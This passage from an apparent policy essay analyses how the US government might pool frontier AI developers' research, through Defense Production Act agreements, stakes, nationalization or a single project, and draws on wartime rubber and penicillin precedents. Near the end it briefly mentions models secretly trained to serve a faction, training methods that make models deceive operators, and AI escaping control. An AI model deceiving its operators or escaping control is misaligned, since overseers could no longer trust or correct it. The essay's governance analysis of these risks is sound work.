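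An agreement to hold back a dangerous model would be harder to defend. If two leading developers promised each other not to release their next models for six months, customers would have less to choose from. A court might treat the promise as an ordinary agreement between competitors to restrict output, whatever the reason for it.

### Agreements that the government approves

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield explained why companies might want such agreements. A developer that fears falling behind may spend too little on safety, even if every developer would prefer that all of them spent more. An agreement could solve this problem, but the companies would need to know that it was legal.

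The Defense Production Act offers one way to make it legal. Congress passed the act in 1950 in response to the Korean War, and it still gives the president broad powers over industry, as Neenan and Nicastro (2023), in *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, explain. Section 708 lets competitors make "voluntary agreements" under official supervision. The procedure has five main steps:

1. The president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or to preparations for it.
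2. The official whom the president puts in charge consults the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission, and needs the Attorney General's approval before calling the companies together.
3. Government officials chair the meetings and keep records, and the antitrust agencies can monitor what the companies do.
4. Before an agreement takes effect, the official certifies that the national defense needs it. The Attorney General must also find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose.
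5. The agreement lapses after five years unless officials renew it.

A member later sued under the antitrust laws can defend itself by proving that it acted within the agreement and followed the rules. The defense fails if the other side shows that the member acted in order to violate those laws. The wartime immunity of 1942 gave companies stronger protection by barring such suits outright.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used section 708 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) to let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate and share information. The agreement took effect in August 2020, and the first detailed plan under it covered protective equipment such as masks. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that FEMA said it may have had too few trained staff to manage its DPA powers.

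The agreement helped companies decide where to send scarce goods, which required them to reveal much less than teaching one another how to make those goods would have. The best-known transfer of know-how between American rivals during the pandemic came through a separate contract, which the Biden administration brokered in March 2021. Under it, Merck would help make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. The administration also used the Defense Production Act to help equip Merck's plants.

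The government is using Section 708 again. On June 11, 2026, President Trump authorized the Secretary of War to arrange voluntary agreements among munitions makers, citing limited production capacity and fragile supply chains (Federal Register, 2026). *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026) reports that Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy, said the agreements would let companies discuss shared supply problems and "essentially collude". Cadenazzi had been pushing for the arrangement for nine months.

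AI developers could use the same procedure to exchange safety research or agree on security measures, and perhaps to delay a release. The president would have to connect the agreement to national defense, which would be easier for an agreement to protect model weights from foreign spies than for one to slow development generally. Section 708 only removes a legal risk, so a company with a large lead would still have little reason to give its methods to a competitor.

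### From partnership to a single project

A public-private partnership would combine the companies' main research as well as their safety findings. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted one in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI developers and cloud-computing companies to join the government more or less voluntarily in something like a joint venture, perhaps through defense contracts. He wanted to keep China from stealing American weights and methods, and to give the United States a long enough lead that it could use some of the time for safety work.

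The argument about the lead depends on who a company's nearest rival is. Suppose an American developer is 12 months ahead of the best foreign one but only two months ahead of another American company. If it stops for six months to study a dangerous model, the other American company overtakes it. If the two had merged, they could pause for the same six months and still be six months ahead of the foreign developer. The benefit disappears if spies copy the model's weights, or if the merged project uses its lead to go faster.

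OpenAI's 2018 charter contained a private version of this idea. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. AGI usually means AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task.

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, describes an AI project shared by allied governments and modeled on the satellite consortium that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. The consortium's members paid for a common network, and each country's votes depended on its share of the investment, so the United States began with a majority. A similar AI project would give allies some control over the technology while leaving the United States enough influence to make joining worthwhile. In *Machines of Loving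 Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that a coalition of democracies stay ahead in AI by securing its supply of chips and limiting its adversaries' access to them, a plan that would not require AI companies to merge.

The most complete way for a government to combine developers' work is through a single national project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission described this as a race, so the program's main purpose was speed.

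*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how to make a government-led AGI project less dangerous, but takes no position on whether the government should start one. A board of technical experts would have to approve each major training run. Before moving to the next stage of development, staff would have to make a positive case that doing so was safe, and they would have a protected way to object. The paper also cites a RAND Corporation finding that companies may be unable to protect their model weights from determined foreign governments without official help. That is a good argument for government help with security, but officials could give that help to several separate companies.

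Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, examine a national project as one of four possible futures. In their view, its advantages are that a central authority could impose safeguards and that fewer groups would have access to the most capable models. But they consider it unacceptably dangerous and prefer an international system for halting AI development.

### Government stakes and nationalization

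Other proposals would change who owns the companies. By early June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the public take 50% of AI companies' stock. President Trump said he would meet the heads of leading AI companies to discuss a government stake, which he said would "create almost a partnership with the American public". Masnick (2026), in *nationalizing*, a collection of posts from the technology blog Techdirt, quotes this remark and mentions later reports that OpenAI was discussing a 5% stake. In October the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for full nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction and arguing that the public cannot leave it to oligarchs.

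These plans are meant to give the public control or a share of the profits, and would not by themselves combine anyone's research. If the government owned 5% of OpenAI, Google would learn nothing about how OpenAI trains its models. Even full ownership might not be enough, since the wartime tire companies kept their compounding methods secret while running government-owned plants. A government that owned half the shares in several rivals could press them to share research or merge, but that would be a separate decision.

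The Pentagon has already used the Defense Production Act to buy into a company. In July 2025 MP Materials, which mines rare earth elements, announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its stock. The company's filings cited section 303 of the act, which covers purchases and subsidies but does not mention shares. A House bill to rewrite the act, H.R. 7688, would set limits on such investments. The Congressional Research Service lists three of them:

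- The government could not use the act to acquire shares if it would end up with 15% or more of a company.
- It could invest only in a company that could not raise more equity privately on commercially reasonable terms.
- It would have to seek to sell its shares as soon as that was commercially feasible.

A 5% stake in OpenAI would fall below the size limit, but OpenAI has raised so much from private investors that it would probably fail the test of need. Sanders's plan would require a new law in any case. A House committee approved H.R. 7688 by 41 votes to none in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

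### What the government could compel

The government might want to combine research that companies refuse to share. The Defense Production Act contains several powers that officials might try to use:

| Power | What it allows | Limit for combining AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Priority orders and allocation | Officials can make a company accept government contracts and fill them first, and can control the distribution of scarce supplies | The power covers materials, services and facilities, and it is unclear whether it reaches weights |
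| Financing | The government can offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies | A company can turn the money down |
| Voluntary agreements | Competitors can cooperate with a defense against antitrust suits | No company has to join |
| Demands for information | Officials can require a company to report on its business | Officials must usually keep the information confidential |
| Requisition | Officials could take property | Congress let this power expire in 1953 |

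Officials have already used the Defense Production Act to learn about AI companies' work. Under President Biden, the government used it to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results, according to Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Hastings-Woodhouse. Companies had to notify the government before training such a model and disclose the results of their attempts to provoke dangerous behavior, but the government did not specify which tests to run. It dropped the requirement in January 2025.

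A future president could ask for more, including details of training methods. A company that willfully refused would risk a fine of up to $10,000, and the person responsible could face up to a year in prison. But the act generally requires officials to keep the answers confidential, so they could not simply pass one company's methods to its rivals.

The case for compelling a company to hand over its weights is also weak. Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that when Congress first renewed the act, in 1953, it let the power to requisition property lapse. Officials could try a priority order instead, but under the Commerce Department's rules a supplier can normally reject an order for something it does not supply. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the use of their leading models but keep the weights, so the government would have a much stronger claim to priority service from a model than to a copy of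 it. Even if a company had to deliver its weights to the government for defense work, it would not have agreed to let Google or Meta use them.

Computing power would give officials more leverage. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government could reserve so much of it for its own project that nobody else could train a leading model. The companies would remain legally independent but might have little choice about joining. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the act appears to allow this, but adds that the plan's feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

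A president who wanted to force companies to pool model weights or methods would probably need a new law. Because weights and trade secrets are valuable property, the companies would probably also seek compensation under the Fifth Amendment.

### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic in a dispute over how the military could use the company's AI model, Claude (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not agree to mass surveillance of Americans or to fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a few days to change its mind and said that otherwise he might invoke the act or declare Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain.

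Amodei replied that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that Anthropic endangered it. Anthropic refused, and President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, while the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

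The government had asked for wider use of a service it was already buying, one of the easiest demands to defend under the act. But it chose to punish the company in other ways, so the courts did not have to decide whether the act could force a developer to change its terms. A demand for weights or training methods would have raised harder questions.

### Is the act still in force?

As of December 5, 2026, the act is in force, but most of its powers are due to expire on December 11. A clause in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the expiry date from September 30. The clause was part of a temporary funding measure that became law on September 2, as GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported.

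At the end of November Congress had not agreed on a next step. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) called another temporary measure the most likely outcome, and one senator expected it to last until February or March. The act has lapsed before, most recently for several weeks in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new contracts with priority ratings, according to the law firm Haynes Boone.

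If Congress missed the deadline to reauthorize the Defense Production Act, the government would lose most of its power to compel AI companies but could still approve agreements between them under Section 708. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists that section among the few provisions that have no expiration date.

H.R. 7688 would extend the expiring powers to September 30, 2031, but narrow them. The president could issue priority orders only in response to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The bill would also create a subcommittee to study how AI and other new technologies affect national defense.

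### The case against consolidation

Opponents' most serious worry is that a government in control of the most capable AI could escape the checks on its power. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), another Forethought study, found it very unclear whether merging the leading Western projects would be good overall, but tentatively opposed it because of the risk of concentrated power. With several developers, an official who wanted to misuse AI would need the help of more than one organization, and each could expose what the others were doing.

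Barnett and Scher reach a similar judgment by comparing risks. They think a national project is less likely than the present light regulation to let terrorists or other outsiders misuse AI, but more likely to lead to war between great powers or to lasting authoritarian rule. They rate the danger of losing control of the AI as high in both cases. These ratings are their own judgments, but they bear on the claim that a merger would give developers more time for safety work. If the project's leaders believe they are in a race with China, they may be unwilling to give up any of their lead for that work.

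Critics also expect presidents to use such powers for political ends. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that administrations of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidizing favored industries. Law professor Ilya Somin makes the same complaint about government ownership in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026). He argues that seizing half of a company's stock would violate the Fifth Amendment's ban on taking property without compensation and would give the government dangerous control over a vital industry, in ways that resemble Trump's own policies. The constitutional objection would not apply to a stake that a company sold willingly, but a company that depends on federal contracts may find it hard to turn down a government offer.

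The Anthropic dispute supports this worry. After the company objected to certain uses of its product, the president cut it off from the whole federal government. Anthropic could survive because it had other customers, and the Pentagon could turn to another supplier. In a single national project, staff who objected to a use of the model would have nowhere else to build one, and the government would depend on one organization's technical choices.

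A merger could also weaken competition in research. Rival developers try different approaches, and customers can leave a company whose models are unreliable. Adam Thierer argues in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central control, always in the name of goals such as safety, security or protecting jobs, and he sees the current proposals as the latest example. This pattern is a reason to examine the proposals closely, but it can't show that they are wrong, since some technologies, such as nuclear weapons, came under state control for good reasons.

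Supporters of public control can answer that private ownership also concentrates power, which is Ackerman's main complaint. The choice between the two then depends largely on whether anyone could restrain a government project. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give an oversight board legal authority to block the project's decisions. A president could abolish a board created only by executive order.

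## How far the wartime cases apply to AI

Officials and commentators often compare AI to nuclear weapons, and some call for a new Manhattan Project, as Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, points out. Synthetic rubber and penicillin are closer precedents for combining AI developers' work, because commercial rivals held much of the knowledge and went on competing afterward. Anyone who relies on them has to defend a series of claims:

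1. Rival companies shared their knowledge under government direction.
2. The sharing sped up a technology that the country badly needed.
3. The country needs AI in a similar way.
4. The government could therefore get AI developers to share their knowledge.
5. It should do so.

### Testing the precedent

Rivals shared patents and research reports, but less fully than the word "pooling" suggests. The tire makers and the larger drug companies withheld some of their know-how, and all the companies remained separate. These cases are therefore a much better precedent for licensing and exchanging reports than for a merger.

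It's less clear how much sharing research sped up the wartime programs, since construction money, priority for scarce equipment and public research explain a large part of the rise in output. A government that copied only the sharing would leave out most of what made the programs work.

AI may well matter as much to the United States as rubber did in 1942, but the need is harder to define. The Baruch committee calculated that the country would be 211,000 tons short of rubber by the start of 1944. Nobody can say how capable an AI system the country needs, or by when. Some people want stronger models before China has them, while others mainly want good evidence that strong models are safe. Developers would have to share different things for each purpose.

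People also disagree about whether the government could run such an effort. In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist Sebastien Laye cited the public-private program that produced COVID-19 vaccines in about a year. He was certain that similar coordination could, also within a year, produce AI able to compress ten years of AI research into one. But he also described a workshop where forecasters and policy experts doubted that the government could manage AI development directly, because the talent is specialized and works mostly for private companies. The vaccine program is weak evidence about how soon an AI breakthrough would come. Under Laye's own fairly modest plan, the government would set goals and tests, coordinate computing power and help companies keep out spies.

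### The conditions behind wartime sharing

The rubber and penicillin programs had several advantages that an AI program would lack:

| Condition | Synthetic rubber | Penicillin | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the product already worked? | Yes, in Germany | Yes, in a few patients | Current models work, but nobody knows how to make far stronger ones reliably safe |
| Who was the main buyer? | The government | The government at first | Businesses and consumers |
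| Who owned the plants? | Mostly the government | Mostly companies | Private companies |
| Was there a common enemy? | Yes, in wartime | Yes, in wartime | China is a rival, but the two countries are not at war |
| When would the effort end? | With the war emergency | With the war | No obvious end |
| Could people write the knowledge down? | The recipe, but not all the plant experience | Feeding methods, but not all the skill of running a tank | Code and weights, but not all of the researchers' judgment |

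How well pooling works for research depends most on the goal. Companies making GR-S or growing penicillin were trying to produce something that already existed, and they could tell when they had succeeded. But nobody knew how to synthesize penicillin, and almost two years of research with shared reports produced only traces of the drug. Making AI systems safe when they are more capable than their makers is more like the synthesis problem. Sharing might help, but the wartime record gives no reason to expect a quick solution.

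Model weights and code are easier to transfer than anything in the wartime programs, because they are files that a company can copy exactly. The skill needed to build the next model is harder to transfer. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent a few years doing technical work at a leading developer, argues that nobody has a dependable recipe for a better model. Researchers often have to guess, and some experiments succeed for reasons they can't explain. Meta hired top researchers from its rivals with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but by early 2026 it still had not caught up.

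Researchers can also leave. Employers in California can't stop them from joining a competitor, and many of the most valuable ones are already rich. In a scenario that jhallard invents, the government forces a developer to change its model. A few senior researchers resign, the others stop working late, and investors and customers begin to worry, so the government ends up controlling a company that no longer leads the field.

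Staff might instead accept a project they believed in, as many scientists did during the war. And jhallard concedes that developers are trying to automate the research that gives their employees this bargaining power. If they succeed, more of the know-how will be in files and models that a company could hand over, and a government will find it easier to control a few executives than hundreds of indispensable researchers.

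The government has less to offer AI companies than it had to offer rubber companies. In 1942 nobody else would pay for a butadiene plant. But America's largest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, roughly 2% of the country's economic output, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). By comparison, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts the government's peak annual spending on the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of output and on the Apollo moon program at 0.8%.

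Frontier AI labs also have customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. A company growing that fast would lose more by showing its methods to a competitor than a wartime-style fixed fee would cover.

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of what they use. Anthropic has agreed to rent an entire data center from its rival xAI, in a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. Competitors can evidently share hardware without government help and without telling each other how they train their models.

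Electricity is a better bargaining tool. Berg and Ho estimate that a hypothetical project with the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. A government could speed up power plants for the project and give priority to its equipment orders. But it could do the same for several companies and ask each for safety or security commitments in return.

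The lack of a common enemy may be harder to overcome. The Associated Press' *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026) describes the United States and China racing to build stronger models while both voice concern about the risks. Many people see China as the main danger, while Barnett and Scher expect that AI far more capable than people would, by default, escape human control whichever country built it. Anthropic has called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development of the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Companies that agree to cooperate could still disagree about whether they are doing so to win the race or to slow it.

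### How quickly AI capabilities spread

A tire company that bought a rival's tire could test it, but still had to work out how to make one. An AI developer can learn more from a rival's product through distillation, in which it sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, without seeing the stronger model's weights.

Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese documents, including papers, patents and company disclosures. The documents show Chinese organizations finding increasingly sophisticated ways to train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, which could weaken US limits on chip sales. But evidence that these organizations use distillation doesn't establish how much of China's progress comes from it.

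Capabilities also spread when developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general capability index. The gap seems to be somewhat wider for hacking skills. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put that gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months.

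A pool of American developers would therefore have a head start of months unless it could stop capabilities from leaking. It could make distillation much harder by keeping its best models off the market, but it would lose the revenue from them and leave customers with weaker tools. It would also need rules for members that publish weights, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

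Even a few months can be useful. AISI describes the gap in hacking skills as time for defenders to prepare before attackers can get similar capabilities without safeguards. Developers can help without combining their research, by warning the people who maintain vulnerable software and giving them early access to strong models.

### What pooling does to a race

Officials designed the wartime programs to raise output. Nobody wanted American companies to slow down, and the contest with Germany and Japan continued regardless of any agreements between those companies. Some supporters of a single AI project want it to create a lead long enough to allow a pause, but neither rubber nor penicillin is a precedent for that.

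An illustrative example shows how such a lead might arise. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers used at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Computing power, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 |
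| Total | 6,127,000 |

The total is about 3.5 times what OpenAI had alone. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, and at that pace it would reach that total by itself in about 11 months.

Suppose that progress depends only on the computing power of each country's largest developer, and that this quadruples every year both in the United States and in a rival country. If the American companies combine, their lead in months becomes:

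*L* + 12 log₄(*a*/*b*) − *d*

Here *L* is the American lead before the American projects combine. Pooling multiplies the computing power of the largest American project by *a*. If the rival country pools too, the computing power of its largest project is multiplied by *b*; otherwise *b* is 1. The merger delays American progress by *d* months. Seven months can serve as *L*, since that is the average gap between the best American and Chinese models since 2023, according to Epoch AI. The gap has ranged from four months to 14.

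| What happens | Calculation, in months | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| The American companies stay separate | 7 | 7 |
| They combine with no problems | 7 + 11 | 18 |
| They combine, but leaks close half the gap | (7 + 11) ÷ 2 | 9 |
| They combine, but the merger costs six months | 7 + 11 − 6 | 12 |
| They combine, and the rival country combines four equal developers | 7 + 11 − 12 | 6 |
| The merger costs six months and the rival country also combines | 7 + 11 − 6 − 12 | 0 |

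If everything went well, the American project could spend 11 months on safety work and still be seven months ahead. But if the rival country also pooled its computing power, the American lead would end up slightly shorter than before. The rival gains more from pooling in this example because its computing power was evenly divided among four developers, while OpenAI already had over a quarter of the American total.

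The theft of a finished model would do more damage than any leak listed in the table. The rival would catch up as soon as it got the model running, although it would still need chips to use it widely and know-how to build the next one.

The 11-month gain is probably too high. Under the example's assumptions, a seven-month lead means the rival's largest developer has about 45% of OpenAI's computing power, or nearly 800,000 H100 equivalents. But according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, all Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about a million H100 equivalents. They also rent some chips, but Chinese developers seem to have stayed close with much less computing power than the example requires. If so, extra chips would add less to the American lead than the formula predicts.

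Berg and Ho reach a similar figure by a different method. They estimate that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring larger training runs forward by about a year. They also warn that more chips don't remove every delay, because developers need time for smaller experiments before a large training run. The gain would also come only once, because after the merger the project could grow only as fast as it could get new chips and electricity.

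A longer lead also has to serve some purpose. Barnett and Scher list measuring the American lead and turning it into a decisive advantage as problems a national project would have to solve. If the project's leaders did not know how far ahead they were, they would find it hard to justify a pause. If they planned to use the lead to dominate other countries, those countries would have a strong reason to speed up.

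### One project or several

A single project would avoid some duplication. Five developers may each spend heavily to learn that the same idea doesn't work, whereas a merged project could test it once and give the spare chips to safety researchers. But some repetition is useful, because a result is more trustworthy when two teams reach it independently. The developers could also publish their failed safety experiments, which would remove part of the waste without a merger.

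The rubber program is a good argument for keeping several technical routes open, because officials planned around petroleum and then had to rely on alcohol. A national AI project could likewise commit to the wrong approach. To guard against this, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving each line of safety research its own team. That would help, although the same leadership would still control every team's budget and computing power. An independent company can continue with an idea the national project rejected.

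In its 2024 study of a single Western project, Forethought accepts that a merger would probably reduce racing between American companies but doubts that the effect would be large, since teams inside the project could still compete and the government could regulate separate companies instead. Competition can also improve safety when companies look for flaws in one another's models or publish safety research to win trust. But good regulation may prove impossible in such a new field, and Forethought acknowledges that this would weaken its tentative case against a merger.

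Security may be the best reason to merge. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could draw on more government help. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American developer. If so, a merger could weaken security, because the staff and systems brought in from each company might give spies access to the others' secrets. Forethought adds that a single project would be a more attractive target, and that a very large one would have more people and buildings to protect.

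Despite its title, CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* concludes that AI needs a network of companies more than it needs scientists in secluded laboratories, because much of the progress comes from refining known methods. It suggests that the Army could form teams of counterintelligence agents, data scientists and cybersecurity specialists to protect these separate companies. Companies might still lack the discipline to follow strict security rules, so the government would have to inspect them.

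The danger of concentrated power is harder to address. A developer could secretly train a model to serve one person or faction, and Forethought points out that a single project would leave fewer outside experts able to detect this. A single project would also have less reason to sell its best models, so the public could fall far behind the people who controlled them.

Supporters of a merger can reply that power is already concentrated. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to a president with sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, because one person can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. Their decisions aren't democratic just because there are five of them. But the head of a company must still obey laws the company didn't write and worry about competitors, while a national project could have the state's power behind it and no competitors.

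Some designs fall between the two. Forethought suggests a central project that would do only the first and most expensive stage of training, along with safety tests. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would then adapt them and compete to sell them. Or the companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. The approval system seems safer to try first, because a government could drop it if it failed. Breaking up a merged project would be much harder once its staff had learned each other's methods.

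### What a modern agreement would have to specify

An agreement would first have to define what the companies must share. Security warnings and safety test results are the easiest place to start, because a company can reveal them without teaching a rival to build a better model. The boundaries will still cause arguments. For instance, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves both its safety and its commercial value. Goodrich and the government disagreed over whether a research agreement covered synthetic natural rubber, so a modern agreement should name someone to settle such disputes quickly. It should also state whether it covers research that a company pays for itself.

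Payment should reward both the company that finds something useful and the company that adopts it. The butadiene agreement penalized companies for using a rival's process. An AI agreement could avoid this by paying inventors from a public fund. If Anthropic found a better test for deception and Google adopted it, the government would pay Anthropic without charging Google. The government could hold back part of the money until an outside laboratory confirmed that the test worked. Computing power is easier to price, since companies already rent it to one another.

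Access rules would have to cover people as well as files. AI companies could show rivals' reports only to employees working on the problem, as the synthetic penicillin contracts required. They could also let outside researchers test a model in a secure facility without giving them a copy of its weights. Protecting a rival's methods would be harder if an engineer who had learned them took a job at a third company. The agreement could restrict what the engineer disclosed, but the engineer would still remember the methods.

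An independent technical judge would need far more help than the rubber program's one part-time adviser had. The judge should have a permanent staff that the companies neither lend nor pay, and enough computing power to repeat important experiments. jhallard warns that governments tend to measure what they can easily see, such as test scores and compliance paperwork, and may miss the skills that keep a developer ahead. People who have trained large models would be more likely to notice those skills, though many would have worked for one of the companies.

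Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams report at regular intervals, whenever a model shows a listed dangerous capability, and whenever effective computing power, which accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips, grows by a set amount. In 2025 OpenAI's safety rules called for new tests after each doubling, Anthropic's after each fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after each sixfold increase. If effective computing power quadrupled every year, tests would come about every six, 12 and 16 months, respectively. A joint agreement would need a single figure, and a doubling seems the safest of the three when rivals can catch up within months. Staff should also be able to object through a representative who keeps their names secret, as Hastings-Woodhouse recommends.

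Newcomers to an AI agreement would need published terms. Without them, they would have to bargain over what was "reasonable", as newcomers to butadiene did after the war. The agreement could set the price of joining in advance and let small companies contribute test results instead of money. Forethought also suggests requiring the leading developer to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. This would limit how far one company could pull ahead, but each buyer would give spies another place to steal the weights.

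Foreign outsiders need separate rules. Allies might expect a say in decisions as well as access to the models. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty for governments that want to build AGI together. It could make sense to send some warnings to Chinese developers too, because Americans would be safer if everyone stopped using a training method that makes models deceive their operators. The companies should agree beforehand on who may send such a warning, since an emergency might leave no time to negotiate.

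The agreement should end on a fixed date unless Congress votes to renew it. The butadiene agreement outlasted the war by seven years, and competition with China has no obvious end. Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act can run for five years, more than eight times the average American lead over China. A first term of one or two years would be more sensible. The companies should also decide at the outset which licenses would survive, who would have to delete copied files, and when they could stop reporting new research.
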